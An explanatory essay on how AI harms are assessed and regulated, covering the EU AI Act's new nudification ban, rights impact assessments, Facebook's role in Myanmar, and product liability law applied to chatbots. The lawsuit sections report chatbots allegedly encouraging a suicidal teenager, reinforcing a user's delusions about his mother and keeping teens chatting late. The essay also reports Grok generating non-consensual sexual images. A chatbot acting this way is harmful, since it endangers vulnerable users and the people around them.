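The Commission also wanted to abolish public registration for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). Parliament and the member states kept it, but a provider no longer has to publish its reasons or the countries where it sells the system. Authorities can still request the full reasoning.

### A ban defined by its victims

The Omnibus also added a prohibition. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, used a new feature to undress women in photographs. European Newsroom cites a CNN count of at least 6,700 sexual images generated with Grok on 5 and 6 January, many of women or minors. A Commission spokesman called this "illegal" and "appalling".

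The Commission opened an investigation into X that month. But the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms and search engines, so an independent "nudification" app could fall outside it, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that the Omnibus was an opportunity to close this gap.

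Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these rules in either of two situations:

- It intends the system to produce such material.
- The system's design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safeguards.

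A deployer breaks them only by using a system for that purpose. The Act doesn't count private, non-professional users as deployers, though criminal law may apply to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

None of the company capability thresholds covered this harm. It falls far below OpenAI's minimum for severe harm, and it depends on realistic image editing, which has many innocent uses. Two identical pictures can differ in law because only one subject consented, and no test of the model can detect that. The regulation's recitals therefore leave providers free to develop the ability itself. Capabilities still matter as evidence once the law has identified the victim. To decide whether the result is foreseeable, a regulator would probably try to produce such a picture with ordinary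 prompts.

EDRi agrees that the abuse is severe but considers the ban hasty and possibly too broad. It fears that providers will filter lawful adult content out of caution, and that the provider of a general-purpose system could be held liable merely because someone misused it. The reference to "significant technical modification" partly addresses the second concern. The recitals refer to the state of the art, but how much filtering is adequate remains a matter of judgement.

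The ban came eleven months after the images, which is quick for EU legislation, but the people pictured had already suffered the harm.

### Closed lists and self-assessment

A list of uses protects only against harms that its drafters anticipated. Nudification apps, for example, were not in Annex III. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) describes the high-risk cases as a closed list. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas if they are as dangerous as those already listed, but adding a ninth area requires new legislation. The advantage of a list is that a bank can look up credit scoring and see whether it is high-risk, without first assessing how dangerous its system is.

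Self-assessment is harder to defend. For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own compliance, and the deployer writes its own FRIA despite having a commercial or administrative interest in going ahead. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), which draws on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' interviews with providers, deployers and experts, concluded that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. The Commission's template, to which the agency contributed, may help. A regulator can also investigate and order corrections, but it needs a reason to investigate, and people whom a system has wrongly refused may not know that it was involved.

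The Act contains no firm duty to consult affected people. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint that sets out a participatory version of the FRIA, notes that Recital 96 only suggests involving stakeholders. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the lack of binding participation and the FRIA's limited scope. The European Parliament's 2023 draft included two stricter rules that were dropped during negotiations. It would have given representatives of affected groups six weeks to respond, and barred deployers from using a system if they could not find a plan to mitigate the risks.

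Consultation takes time, and a bank cannot sensibly interview 100,000 applicants. But it could talk to a debt-advice charity, which meets the people lenders refuse. The bank's own records are least informative about those people.

### The five questions

1. What triggers an assessment? A listed use does, unless the provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption. A FRIA also depends on who the deployer is. For the nudification ban, the trigger is an intended or foreseeable harm combined, in the second case, with inadequate safeguards.

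2. Who carries it out? The provider assesses the system, and certain deployers assess their own use of it. Authorities receive the results of a FRIA but do not have to approve them.

3. Whose harm counts? Anyone's whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system puts at risk, including people who never use it. There is no minimum number of victims, so the 500 households with late rent money count.

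4. How do assessors rate severity? The Act has no common scale. Providers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and deployers describe specific harms to specific groups.

5. What must follow? Once the rules apply, a provider may not sell a high-risk system until it meets the requirements, and nobody may sell a prohibited one. A deployer must plan its oversight and its response to complaints, but Article 27 does not oblige it to abandon a system because the FRIA found a serious risk.

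## Human rights impact assessments

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a study of how a business activity affects human rights. It can cover a mine, a clothing factory or an AI system, and unlike the FRIA, it is not limited to uses listed in law. The usual method comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which apply to every company, whatever its size or country, but create no new legal obligations.

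### The method in the Guiding Principles

Assessors begin with a list of rights that includes, at a minimum, those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two main treaties that put it into law, plus basic labour rights. They then identify the rights-holders, the people whose rights the company could affect. The aim is to understand "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations", so "the public" is too vague. Groups that are already vulnerable deserve particular attention.

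The assessors judge the severity of each impact by its scale, scope and remediability. Scale is how serious the harm is for the victim, and scope is how many people it could affect. Remediability is whether anything could return victims to their previous position or an equivalent one. If a family's rent money arrives late, the harm is fairly easy to put right within a fortnight, but much harder once the family has lost its flat.

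The company should also consult directly with the people it could affect, in a language they speak. If it cannot reach them, it can consult independent experts or local human rights defenders. It should do all this before it enters a market or launches a product, and again when circumstances change, for instance when social tensions rise.

What the company has to do next depends on its involvement in the harm and on its leverage (its ability to change the behaviour of whoever is causing the harm). The examples in this table are hypothetical.

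| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A bank's own scoring system refuses people because of their ethnicity | Stop or prevent the harm, and help to provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | A software firm tunes a police tool to single out a minority, at the police's request | End its contribution, use its leverage to reduce the rest, and help to provide a remedy |
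| Its product links it directly to the harm | A customer uses a firm's language model to harass activists, and the firm did nothing to encourage this | Use its leverage or try to gain some, and consider ending the relationship |

A remedy can be an apology, compensation, or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. A company that is only linked to a harm has no responsibility to provide a remedy, so its responsibility can depend on whether it is judged to have contributed to the harm. Supporting human rights in one place does not offset a company's failure to respect them in another.

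### Why severity comes before likelihood

A company should address all the harms it is involved in, but if it cannot address them all at once, Principle 24 gives priority to the most severe harms and to those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. It does not mention likelihood, whereas ordinary risk management usually multiplies likelihood by severity.

Suppose a small charity uses an AI chatbot to tell survivors of domestic violence about their legal rights and nearby shelters. The company that supplies the chatbot scores two risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity, then multiplies the two scores. The chatbot often gives long and confusing answers, a risk that scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which makes 10. A leaked conversation could also lead a violent ex-partner to a survivor's new address, a risk that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, which makes 5.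 The confusing answers therefore rank first, but under Principle 24 the company would give priority to the leak because it is more severe.

The case for Principle 24 is partly moral. Rights belong to individuals, so the irritation of a thousand users does not outweigh the murder of one woman. Timing also matters, because the supplier can still fix a confusing answer next month, after it has addressed harms that could not be undone. And severity is often easier to judge than likelihood, which may be little more than a guess by a company with an interest in a low estimate.

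A weakness of the rule is that Principle 24 sets no minimum likelihood below which a company may disregard a possible harm, and somebody can always imagine a worse disaster. Assessors can deal with this by rating severity first and considering likelihood when they decide what to do.

### HUDERIA, a version for AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has adapted this method for AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) also covers effects on democracy and the rule of law. It has four elements:

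1. Context-based risk analysis. A team describes the system, the people it may affect, and whatever makes harm more likely in its design, purpose and setting. The team then decides how much further assessment the system needs. It also considers whether AI suits the problem at all, and may decide at this point not to build the system.
2. Stakeholder engagement. The team works out who is most at risk and who has least influence over the system, then chooses a way to involve them. Its members are also supposed to reflect on what their own backgrounds might cause them to miss.
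3. Risk and impact assessment. The team checks its first findings against what it has heard, looks for gaps, and evaluates each harm in more depth.
4. Mitigation plan. The team prefers avoiding a harm to reducing it, reducing it to restoring the victims' position, and restoring that position to paying compensation. Where appropriate, it also sets out how people can obtain a remedy.

The team repeats the process as the system or its surroundings change.

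HUDERIA rates each harm on scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Unlike Principle 24, it therefore uses probability to help set priorities from the start. Scope includes how long the effects last and what share of a particular group they reach, so a team should notice harm concentrated in one group, such as the bank's applicants with short credit histories. The team should also consider whether other systems add to the harm, for example if a welfare office's tool and a tax office's software flagged the same families.

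HUDERIA lets a team make these ratings with numerical scores, a risk matrix or a set of qualitative rules, and choose how to combine the four variables. This makes the method easy to adapt to a hospital or a police force, but two welfare offices could follow the guidance and still rate the same tool differently.

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the HUDERIA methodology in February 2025 and the first set of supporting materials, for the context-based risk analysis, a year later. The Council also launched a training academy and an online platform in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*. HUDERIA is voluntary, even for countries that join the Council's treaty on AI. The April 2026 edition did not yet include the materials on consulting affected people, and that consultation is optional.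 A team can largely complete the context-based risk analysis, the best-developed part of HUDERIA, without consulting affected people.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's military carried out mass atrocities against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. Facebook had become the main source of news for many people in Myanmar. Fewer than 1% of the population had a smartphone or home internet in 2009, but by 2018 about 20 million people used Facebook, roughly as many as used the internet. Algorithms chose which posts each user saw first.

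Facebook (now Meta) paid the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to write *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), and BSR kept editorial control. The work began in May 2018, after the worst of the violence, although the Guiding Principles recommend an assessment before a company enters a market.

BSR consulted about 60 people, including human rights defenders, digital rights activists, start-ups, government representatives and foreign investors. It visited Myanmar twice, once for meetings that Facebook managed and once independently, and also interviewed people outside the country. For safety reasons BSR did not name anyone it consulted, so readers cannot tell whether it spoke to any of the hundreds of thousands of Rohingya who had fled to Bangladesh.

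BSR identified seven priority areas: security, privacy, freedom of expression, children's rights, non-discrimination, standard of living and access to culture. In each area it rated severity first, then likelihood over the next five years, Facebook's involvement, and its leverage. The ratings for security and freedom of expression show how this worked:

| | Security | Freedom of expression |
|---|---|---|
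| Example of a risk | Facebook fails to find and remove posts that promote violence | Facebook removes legitimate posts by mistake |
| Scale | Severe, with lives at risk | Usually less severe |
| Scope | A minority of users, but still a large number | All users |
| Remediability | Facebook can remove the post, but someone may already be injured | Facebook can often restore the post |
| Likelihood | High, and already happening | High for occasional mistakes |
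| Involvement | Directly linked | Contributes, when the mistake is its own |
| Leverage | Some, but the country's history and politics limit it | More over its own mistakes than over the government |

On this analysis, Facebook contributed to harm when it wrongly deleted a post, but was only linked to harm when it wrongly left one up. This is hard to reconcile with the Guiding Principles, in which a company's activities include its omissions. The distinction also mattered in practice, because a company that is only linked to violence has no responsibility to provide a remedy.

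BSR applied these labels to categories of future risk. It did not determine what part Facebook had played in the atrocities, and it said its work was neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticised BSR for focusing on future risks when no one had thoroughly assessed the damage already done. The article also wrongly accused BSR of ignoring the "directly linked" category.

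John Ruggie, who wrote the Guiding Principles, took a stricter view than BSR in 2018. He argued that if a company persistently refuses to make substantial changes to reduce its role in other people's violence, the label "contribution" becomes "inescapable". Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) quotes him and similarly concludes that Meta substantially contributed to the harm and owes the Rohingya a remedy.

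### What followed the assessment

BSR's recommendations included a company-wide human rights policy, closer work with local experts, separate enforcement figures for Myanmar, and preparation for the 2020 elections. Facebook published the whole assessment in November 2018. In the accompanying post, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf that Facebook had not done enough before 2018.

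By then Facebook had hired 99 people who spoke Myanmar's languages to review posts. In the third quarter of 2018 it acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar for hate speech. It had found 63% of them itself, up from 13% at the end of 2017. This is real progress, but the percentage covers only the hate speech that Facebook acted on, so we can't tell from it how much remained on the site.

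The assessment did not cause all of the changes. Facebook banned the head of Myanmar's army and 19 other people and organisations in August 2018, while BSR was still working on the assessment. In 2020 the company began to give UN investigators data it had preserved. It did not ban advertisements linked to the military until after the coup of February 2021.

The survivors have had less success. Amnesty International reports that Meta described Rohingya communities' efforts to get a remedy as requests for "philanthropy". In the United States, two women sued over the destruction of their villages. After a ruling based on Section 230, a law that largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, they asked a federal appeals court to rehear the case. Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

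On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. In *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?*, Solomon (2026) points out that the court can judge states but not companies.

### Assessing generative AI

BSR has since studied generative AI across the industry rather than at a single company, in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*. The assessment covers the chain of businesses behind an AI product, including the suppliers who provide or label training data. BSR argues that a few frontier companies get most of the attention, but decisions elsewhere in the chain also affect people's rights and can have knock-on effects.

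BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, a guide that accompanies the study, applies the ideas of involvement and leverage to these businesses. If the welfare office's tool wrongly flags honest applicants, the office is causing the harm. The company that trained the underlying model might only be linked to the harm, but if it had advertised the model as suitable for detecting fraud, it might be contributing. The company could cut off a customer who reached the model through its servers, but would have much less leverage over one who had downloaded a copy.

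An industry-wide study can help companies ask such questions, but it cannot replace the study of specific people in a specific place that the Guiding Principles call for.

### The case for starting with affected people

People close to a danger may see it long before the developer does. In November 2012 Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a local organisation in Myanmar, raised the problem of hate speech with one of Facebook's policy directors. In March 2015 the researcher Matt Schissler gave a presentation at the company's headquarters, where an employee asked him whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar. He replied that this was a real possibility. Two months later David Madden, who had founded a technology organisation in Myanmar, told staff at headquarters that Facebook could play the role that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Amnesty International lists many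 more warnings.

These activists and researchers were not necessarily members of the group most at risk, but they predicted the worst outcome more than two years in advance. It is hard to think of a test of Facebook's software that could have done the same, because a ranking algorithm can work as its engineers intended and still help spread a call to violence.

Local people also know about habits that engineers in California would have no reason to expect. BSR learned that most users in Myanmar shared a post by copying and pasting its text instead of pressing the "share" button, so removing the original could leave many copies online. Phone shops often set up Facebook accounts for their customers, and some shop owners later used the login details for extortion.

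Starting with affected people also makes it harder to overlook some people's losses when people are better off on average. Facebook gave millions of people in Myanmar a new freedom to speak, organise protests and complain about public services. A survey of its users might well have found that most were better off. But the gravest harm fell on a minority, and Facebook users could attack people who had no account. BSR itself measured the scope of the security risks in terms of Facebook users, which shows that assessors can easily overlook third parties even in a human rights assessment.

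### Objections

The warnings are also evidence against relying on consultation, because Facebook heard them and did too little. Madden thought the company saw Myanmar mainly as a market for growth. The people Facebook met could tell it about the danger but had no power to delay a product or force it to hire more reviewers. Some local groups told BSR they felt Facebook had outsourced policing the site to them.

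Companies also have considerable control over the assessment, since they usually choose the assessor, pay for the work and agree the scope. BSR criticised Facebook, but Facebook commented on the work before BSR finalised it, and the emphasis on future risks suited a company facing questions about its past. Opinio Juris pointed out that the Guiding Principles require companies to "identify and assess" harms, whereas BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" them. Facebook also chose whether to publish the assessment. Writing for BSR in *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, Allison-Hope (2018) praised the company for releasing the text unredacted and setting an example to others, which suggests that such releases are unusual.

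Another objection concerns what counts as an impact. Jacob Metcalf and co-authors argued in a 2021 paper on algorithmic impact assessments that impacts are categories that institutions construct to hold somebody accountable, and that these can differ greatly from the harms people suffer. For example, the first risk in BSR's table of security risks is that hate speech may appear on the platform and Facebook may not find and remove it. Facebook can count these moderation failures and reduce them, but it could meet every moderation target while villages were still being burned.

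Affected people can report only what they can see. The Rohingya and their neighbours could see hateful posts, but not how the algorithms ranked them or who was earning money from them. In 2016 Facebook introduced Instant Articles in Myanmar, a programme that paid publishers according to the clicks and views they attracted. Research by Victoire Rio, cited by Amnesty International, found that six of the ten websites whose content got the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar in 2015 belonged to legitimate media. In 2018, all ten were sites publishing fake news and clickbait. According to Amnesty International, BSR did not directly address the ranking algorithms, in part because Meta had disclosed so little about them. To examine the algorithms' role, an assessor would have needed access to the company's engineers and data as well as to the people affected.

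Nobody can consult people who have not been born yet, or consult anyone about a harm that no one has imagined. Consultation works best when the victims are identifiable and have seen something similar before, as people in Myanmar had during the anti-Muslim riots of 2012 and 2014. It works much less well for an engineered pathogen, whose victims could be anyone and would know less about it than a virologist does.

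### The five questions

1. What triggers an assessment? Under the Guiding Principles, a new activity, a major decision or a change in local conditions should. In practice the company usually decides, and Facebook did so only after the atrocities.

2. Who carries it out? The company does, or a consultant that it selects and pays. HUDERIA is open to public bodies as well.

3. Whose harm counts? That of anyone whose human rights the activity could affect, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. There is no minimum number of victims, but an assessment can still overlook people who do not use the product.

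4. How do assessors rate severity? They consider scale, scope and remediability. The Guiding Principles put the most severe harms first, while HUDERIA weighs severity together with probability.

5. What must follow? A company should stop harms that it causes or contributes to and help to remedy them, and should use its leverage over harms to which it is only linked. The Guiding Principles have no regulator to enforce this, so victims who want more than the company offers need a national law and a court that will hear them.

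## Product safety and product liability law

Product law has two branches, both of which are binding, unlike the UN Guiding Principles. Product safety law aims to prevent harm, or at least further harm, by requiring companies to sell only safe products and letting authorities order recalls. Product liability law makes companies compensate people their products have hurt. If a kettle's handle comes off and someone is scalded, a regulator can order a recall and the injured person can sue for medical bills. The prospect of paying compensation also gives the manufacturer a reason to fix the handle before anyone is hurt.

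Product safety law and product liability law both start from the person who could be hurt. For AI, most attention so far has gone to chatbots' effects on teenagers.

### The general safety duty in the EU

The General Product Safety Regulation, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), has applied to consumer products since December 2024. It covers risks that no more specific EU law addresses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) confirm that chatbots count as products and that safety includes mental health, so a product's design should not cause, for example, depression, anxiety or poor sleep. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

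Before selling a product, the manufacturer must analyse its risks under normal and reasonably foreseeable use. It has to consider whether the product can learn, and pay particular attention to vulnerable consumers such as children. After the sale it must investigate complaints about safety and report any accident in which someone died or suffered serious harm to their health. If the manufacturer has reason to believe that the product is dangerous, it must act immediately, for instance with a warning or a recall.

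The welfare office's fraud-flagging tool falls outside all this, because it is not a consumer product.

### The Safety Gate method, worked for a teenager's chatbot

Safety Gate is the EU's rapid alert system, through which national authorities warn one another about dangerous products. To rate a product, they follow a method in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024):

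1. Write a harm scenario, the shortest path from the product's hazard to an injury, in three to five steps.
2. Estimate the probability of each step over the product's lifetime and multiply the estimates.
3. Rate the severity of the injury from 1 (it heals after first aid) to 4 (it could be fatal).
4. Look up the combination in a grid, which gives a low, medium, high or serious risk.

Suppose an authority assesses a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner, and most of its users are aged 13 to 17. The probabilities below are invented.

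| | Scenario A: a suicidal crisis | Scenario B: lost sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situation | The user tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts: 1 in 20 | The user chats late into the night on most days: 1 in 5 |
| Failure | The chatbot encourages the thoughts or just carries on with the role play: 1 in 50 | The chatbot urges the user to stay: 1 in 4 |
| Harm | The user makes a life-threatening attempt as a result: 1 in 50 | The user develops anxiety that takes weeks of treatment: 1 in 4 |
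| Combined probability | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 80 |
| Severity | 4 | 2 |
| Risk level | High | Serious |

The authority has to use the highest risk level it finds, so it would classify the chatbot as a serious risk because of the lost sleep. Under the UN Guiding Principles, which put severity before likelihood, the suicidal crisis would take priority.

The current method has no separate step for vulnerable consumers. The authority starts with the intended user and considers the type of user when it rates severity, so the result depends heavily on which user it assumes. If it assumed that the user in scenario A was an adult, who is less likely to be in crisis (1 in 50) and less likely to act on a chatbot's words (1 in 200), the overall probability would be 1 in 500,000, which is only a medium risk.

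The estimates of the chatbot's behaviour matter just as much. If it mishandled one crisis in five instead of one in 50, the probability of scenario A for the teenager would be 1 in 5,000, a serious risk. Testers can measure how often the chatbot mishandles a crisis by simulating conversations. The last step is much harder to measure, because the authority needs to know how many users would have made an attempt anyway.

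An authority may presume a serious risk without calculating it if severe harm is probable and consumers cannot reasonably be expected to protect themselves, which is arguably true of a teenager in crisis.

The grid also ignores the number of users. At a rate of 1 in 50,000 users, an app with 10 million teenage users would lead to about 200 life-threatening attempts and an app with 1,000 users would probably lead to none, yet both get the same rating. The severity scale was clearly written for physical injuries, since it refers to hospital visits, lost limbs and percentages of disability. But the UK's method, the *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)*, has a section on psychological harm.

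### What the EU's new liability law covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a day earlier than first printed, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. For example, an older chatbot could come under the directive if its developer replaces the underlying model after that date.

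Liability does not depend on fault, so a victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud and whether or not the user pays. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software developed outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product.

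Information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot, whose output is mostly advice. A claimant would probably do better to argue that the software's safeguards failed than that a particular answer was wrong.

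A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts consider the needs of the group it is meant for and how people, including children, will foreseeably use it. A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by attaching a warning. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

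The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Under the text that the Council of the European Union and Parliament agreed, a claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the company. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

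A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a defence that may appeal to AI developers. But the relevant time includes the period after release for as long as the manufacturer controls the software, so the defence weakens as researchers learn more about how models fail.

### Which damage counts, and whose

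The directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Injury includes psychological harm, provided that a medical professional recognises it. Several harms from earlier examples fall outside this list:

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A defective chatbot causes a teenager's medically certified depression | Yes |
| A defective AI assistant deletes a family's only copy of its photos | Yes, if there is a material loss |
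| The same assistant deletes a company's customer records | No |
| A welfare tool's false alarm delays a family's rent money | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A bank's scoring system refuses an applicant because of ethnicity | No, because discrimination alone does not count |

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, not companies. Its stated aim is to protect consumers and other individuals. A company can usually negotiate a contract with its software supplier or buy insurance, whereas a family can do much less. The directive also excludes damage to data used for work, to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. An insurer that has paid a victim can still take over the victim's claim.

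People injured by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer even if they neither bought nor used it. If defective software causes a self-driving car to hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian can claim against the car's manufacturer. The software's developer may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component.

Companies and victims of discrimination have to rely on other laws. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for any victim to prove fault in court, whatever the type of damage, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who is among those calling for a new proposal. Parliament is divided over such rules. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) cites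 a Green member who supports them and argues that people don't call other products innovative when they are dangerous.

### Late national laws

A directive has to become national law before a victim can use it against a company. The deadline for the Product Liability Directive is 9 December 2026, and many countries look likely to miss it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an August survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting it into national law. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress.

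Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October. Austria had not yet sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Courts in a country that misses the deadline will have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not be enough to help someone suing over software.

The directive is meant to produce the same rules in every EU country, but Reed Smith found some differences. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumptions.

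### How US courts judge a design

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it. The chatbot cases concern defective design and failure to warn.

Courts use two main tests for defective design. One is the consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A jury can easily apply this test to a phone that catches fire, but it is harder to apply to a complicated technology because consumers may have no clear idea how safe the technology should be.

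Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually in comparison with a safer alternative that the manufacturer could have used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion app could stop a role play and show a crisis line whenever a user mentioned suicide. Each year, the feature would cost $4 million and prevent one death, which a jury values at $10 million. On those figures alone, the app looks defective without the feature. But the feature might interrupt thousands of people who were writing fiction or who found it a relief to talk. If the jury valued that yearly loss at more than $6 million, the original design would pass the test.

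California allows claimants to use either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state supreme court ruled that once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's supreme court reaffirmed the consumer expectations test in 2015.

A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a foreseeable danger that users would not recognise. The claimant generally has to show that a warning would have made a difference. When a teenager uses a chatbot, the useful warning might be to the parents, who may not know the account exists.

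Bystanders can also sue over defective products. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an allegedly defective drive shaft crossed the road and hit another car. California's supreme court allowed the people in the other car to claim, and thought that bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product and choose a different one. In a bystander case about a chatbot, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. Adams was 83 when her son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her.

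### Garcia, Raine and the state lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arguing in part that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

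In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The EU draws a similar distinction between software and information. Conway was also not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

The ruling was important but limited, because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and other courts do not have to follow her decision. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

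*Raine v. OpenAI* began in a California court in August 2025. Adam Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after discussing it at length with ChatGPT. His parents allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. They also note that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted material outright, which supports the argument that a safer alternative design was feasible.

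OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT, because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. The argument about his history is harder to answer than the one about misuse, which would probably be weaker under the new EU directive because a company can easily foresee that a teenager will ignore the terms of use.

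The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. A state may find it easier to prove that OpenAI misled the public than to prove why a particular person died, because it can compare the company's statements with its internal evidence.

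### Why no capability threshold covers these cases

The harms in these lawsuits are far smaller than what OpenAI defines as severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI's tracked categories also do not cover how a chatbot treats a user in distress, and neither do Anthropic's thresholds. Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation comes closest, but it too concerns severe harm on a large scale.

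Lowering the capability thresholds would not help much, because the alleged defect is not that the model was too capable. Raine used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far less capable than today's. A more capable model might well be safer in this respect if it recognised a crisis sooner. The risk depends more on the product built around the model: who can open an account, whether the chatbot poses as a lover, and what happens when somebody mentions suicide.

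Companies have other policies for this. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and a month later it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for models. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. These measures address the right risk, but they came after the deaths, and bad results on a mental health test do not trigger the safeguards or halt in development that a Critical rating would.

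The number of people affected could still be very large. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Nobody knows how many of them ChatGPT helped and how many it harmed, and even a small net effect could mean many lives saved or lost.

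### Proving cause, one victim at a time

Chatbot cases are easier to document than most product cases because a complete record of the conversation often survives, showing what the chatbot wrote and when. But the record cannot establish what the user would have done without the chatbot, and suicide usually has several causes. US courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. In a bystander case such as Adams's, the claimant must also connect the chatbot to a crime that someone else committed.

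The problem is worse when a product slightly raises a risk that many people already face. Suppose that among a million teenagers, 5,000 would develop depression in a year without an app, and 6,000 do with it. The app has caused 1,000 cases, but nobody can tell which. For any one of the 6,000, the probability that the app caused the depression is 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%. Civil courts in the US usually require more than 50%, so every claimant could lose even though the total harm is large and well documented.

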